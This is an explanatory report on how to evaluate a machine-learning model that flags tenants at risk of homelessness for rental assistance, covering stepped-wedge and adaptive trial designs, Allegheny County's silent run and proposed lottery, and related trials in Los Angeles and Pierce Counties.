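A phased rollout, such as a stepped-wedge trial, gives everyone help eventually. This suits a programme that is already expanding, such as one that trains staff in a new district every few months. It works poorly for rental assistance, because a tenant facing eviction next month cannot wait six months for help. Researchers also lose the comparison group for later outcomes once the people who waited receive help.

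Adaptive trials change while they are running, under rules that researchers set in advance. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, describe two common types. In response-adaptive randomisation, researchers make participants more likely to be assigned to whichever arm is doing better. In a "drop the loser" design, they close arms that are doing badly. Fewer participants may then receive the worse option, but the trial can cost more and is harder to analyse. Few researchers have adopted such designs.

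Suppose a trial first assigns 100 people to help and 100 to no help, and 20% of each group become homeless. Chance or an early error then leads the researchers to assign 160 of the next 200 people to help. Meanwhile the economy improves, and 10% of each new group become homeless. The help has no effect in either period, but pooling the two periods gives homelessness rates of 13.8% with help and 17.1% without. Comparing people within each period corrects this, but makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

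Ethicists also disagree about whether equipoise still holds once the data start to favour one arm. Heynemann and colleagues cite Alex London's argument that equipoise holds as long as the wider community of experts remains uncertain. This argument is reasonable for early trends, which often reverse.

Adaptive methods have two further drawbacks when help is scarce. First, if the outcome is homelessness within a year, the county will have filled 1,200 places before it has complete results for the first month's tenants. Second, a programme with 100 places cannot move more people into the "help" arm, however well that arm does. It can only shift places between kinds of help or between rules for choosing people.

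### The planned trial in Allegheny County

Before planning a trial, Vajiac and colleagues ran their model silently, with nobody acting on its output. In September 2022 it listed the 100 tenants at highest risk, while the county continued to use its queue. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. Only 12 had received rental assistance, and 17 had become homeless without applying for or receiving help. The silent run was good evidence that the model finds people whom the queue misses. But the researchers also held a list of people in danger whom nobody approached, and doing so again would be hard to justify.

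For the trial, Vajiac and colleagues proposed drawing up one list of tenants with the current process and another with the model, then giving assistance to randomly chosen people on each list. Comparing the two unassisted groups would show which list contained more people at risk. Comparing assisted with unassisted people on the same list would show how much the assistance helped. The second comparison matters more, because a list of people at high risk is of little use if the money does not keep them housed.

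The researchers saw an ethical problem because some applicants would lose assistance they would otherwise have received. They suggested instead comparing people who happen to phone when money is available with people who phone when it has run out. A Chicago study using this method found that callers were 76% less likely to become homeless within six months if funds were available. But the method covers only people who phone. About two-thirds of the tenants who become homeless in Allegheny County never apply, and reaching them is the main purpose of the model.

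The trial does not appear to have gone ahead. At the time of their 2024 paper, Vajiac and colleagues were still discussing its design with the county. Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing Entry Into Homelessness through ML-Informed Rental Assistance*, the project's code page, describes weekly lists of high-risk tenants that the team sends to the county but does not mention a trial. Data-Smart City Solutions describes outreach and a pilot but does not mention randomisation. Baumann, a co-author of the paper, summarises the project in a 2025 thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, but does not report a trial result. In August 2026, Allegheny County's *Data Driven Models* listed four entries, none for rental assistance.

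Many of the people who received assistance in the pilot are still housed, but this is weak evidence for county officials' claim that the first results are a success. In the silent run, 78 of the 100 tenants at highest risk did not use homelessness services within a year, although only 12 had received assistance. The officials' impression that money works better for families with children is weakly supported for the same reason, since such families may be less likely to become homeless even without assistance.

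A trial still looks feasible without reducing the total amount of help. Each month, the county could take the 200 tenants at highest risk and draw lots for its 100 places. If 30 of the 200 would otherwise become homeless, the lottery would reach about 15 of them, compared with 20 under a strict cut-off. Detecting a fall in homelessness from 15% to 7.5% would take about 280 people per arm. Three months would provide enough places, but enrolment would take longer because the same tenants can stay on the list for several months. The lottery would reach about five fewer people each month who would otherwise become homeless, but the county would learn whether money helps the tenants its model identifies.

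Los Angeles County has gone further with a similar programme, the Homelessness Prevention Unit, which uses a predictive model to find people at high risk and offers them money and other support. According to the National Association of Counties, single people receive either $4,000 or $6,000 at random. Everyone in that comparison gets help, but it measures only the effect of the extra $2,000. California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* describes a broader comparison between people referred to the unit and similar people who are not. Outcomes improved during the pilot, but the lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* describes its own methods as limited and gives 2027 as the expected end of the randomised trial.

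A trial in Pierce County is designed to test whether a programme can identify in advance the households that emergency money would help most. *Evaluating the Targeting of Eviction Prevention Services*, its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a plan to randomise eligible applicants to rental assistance, rental assistance with a case manager, or neither. The registered end date is November 2028.
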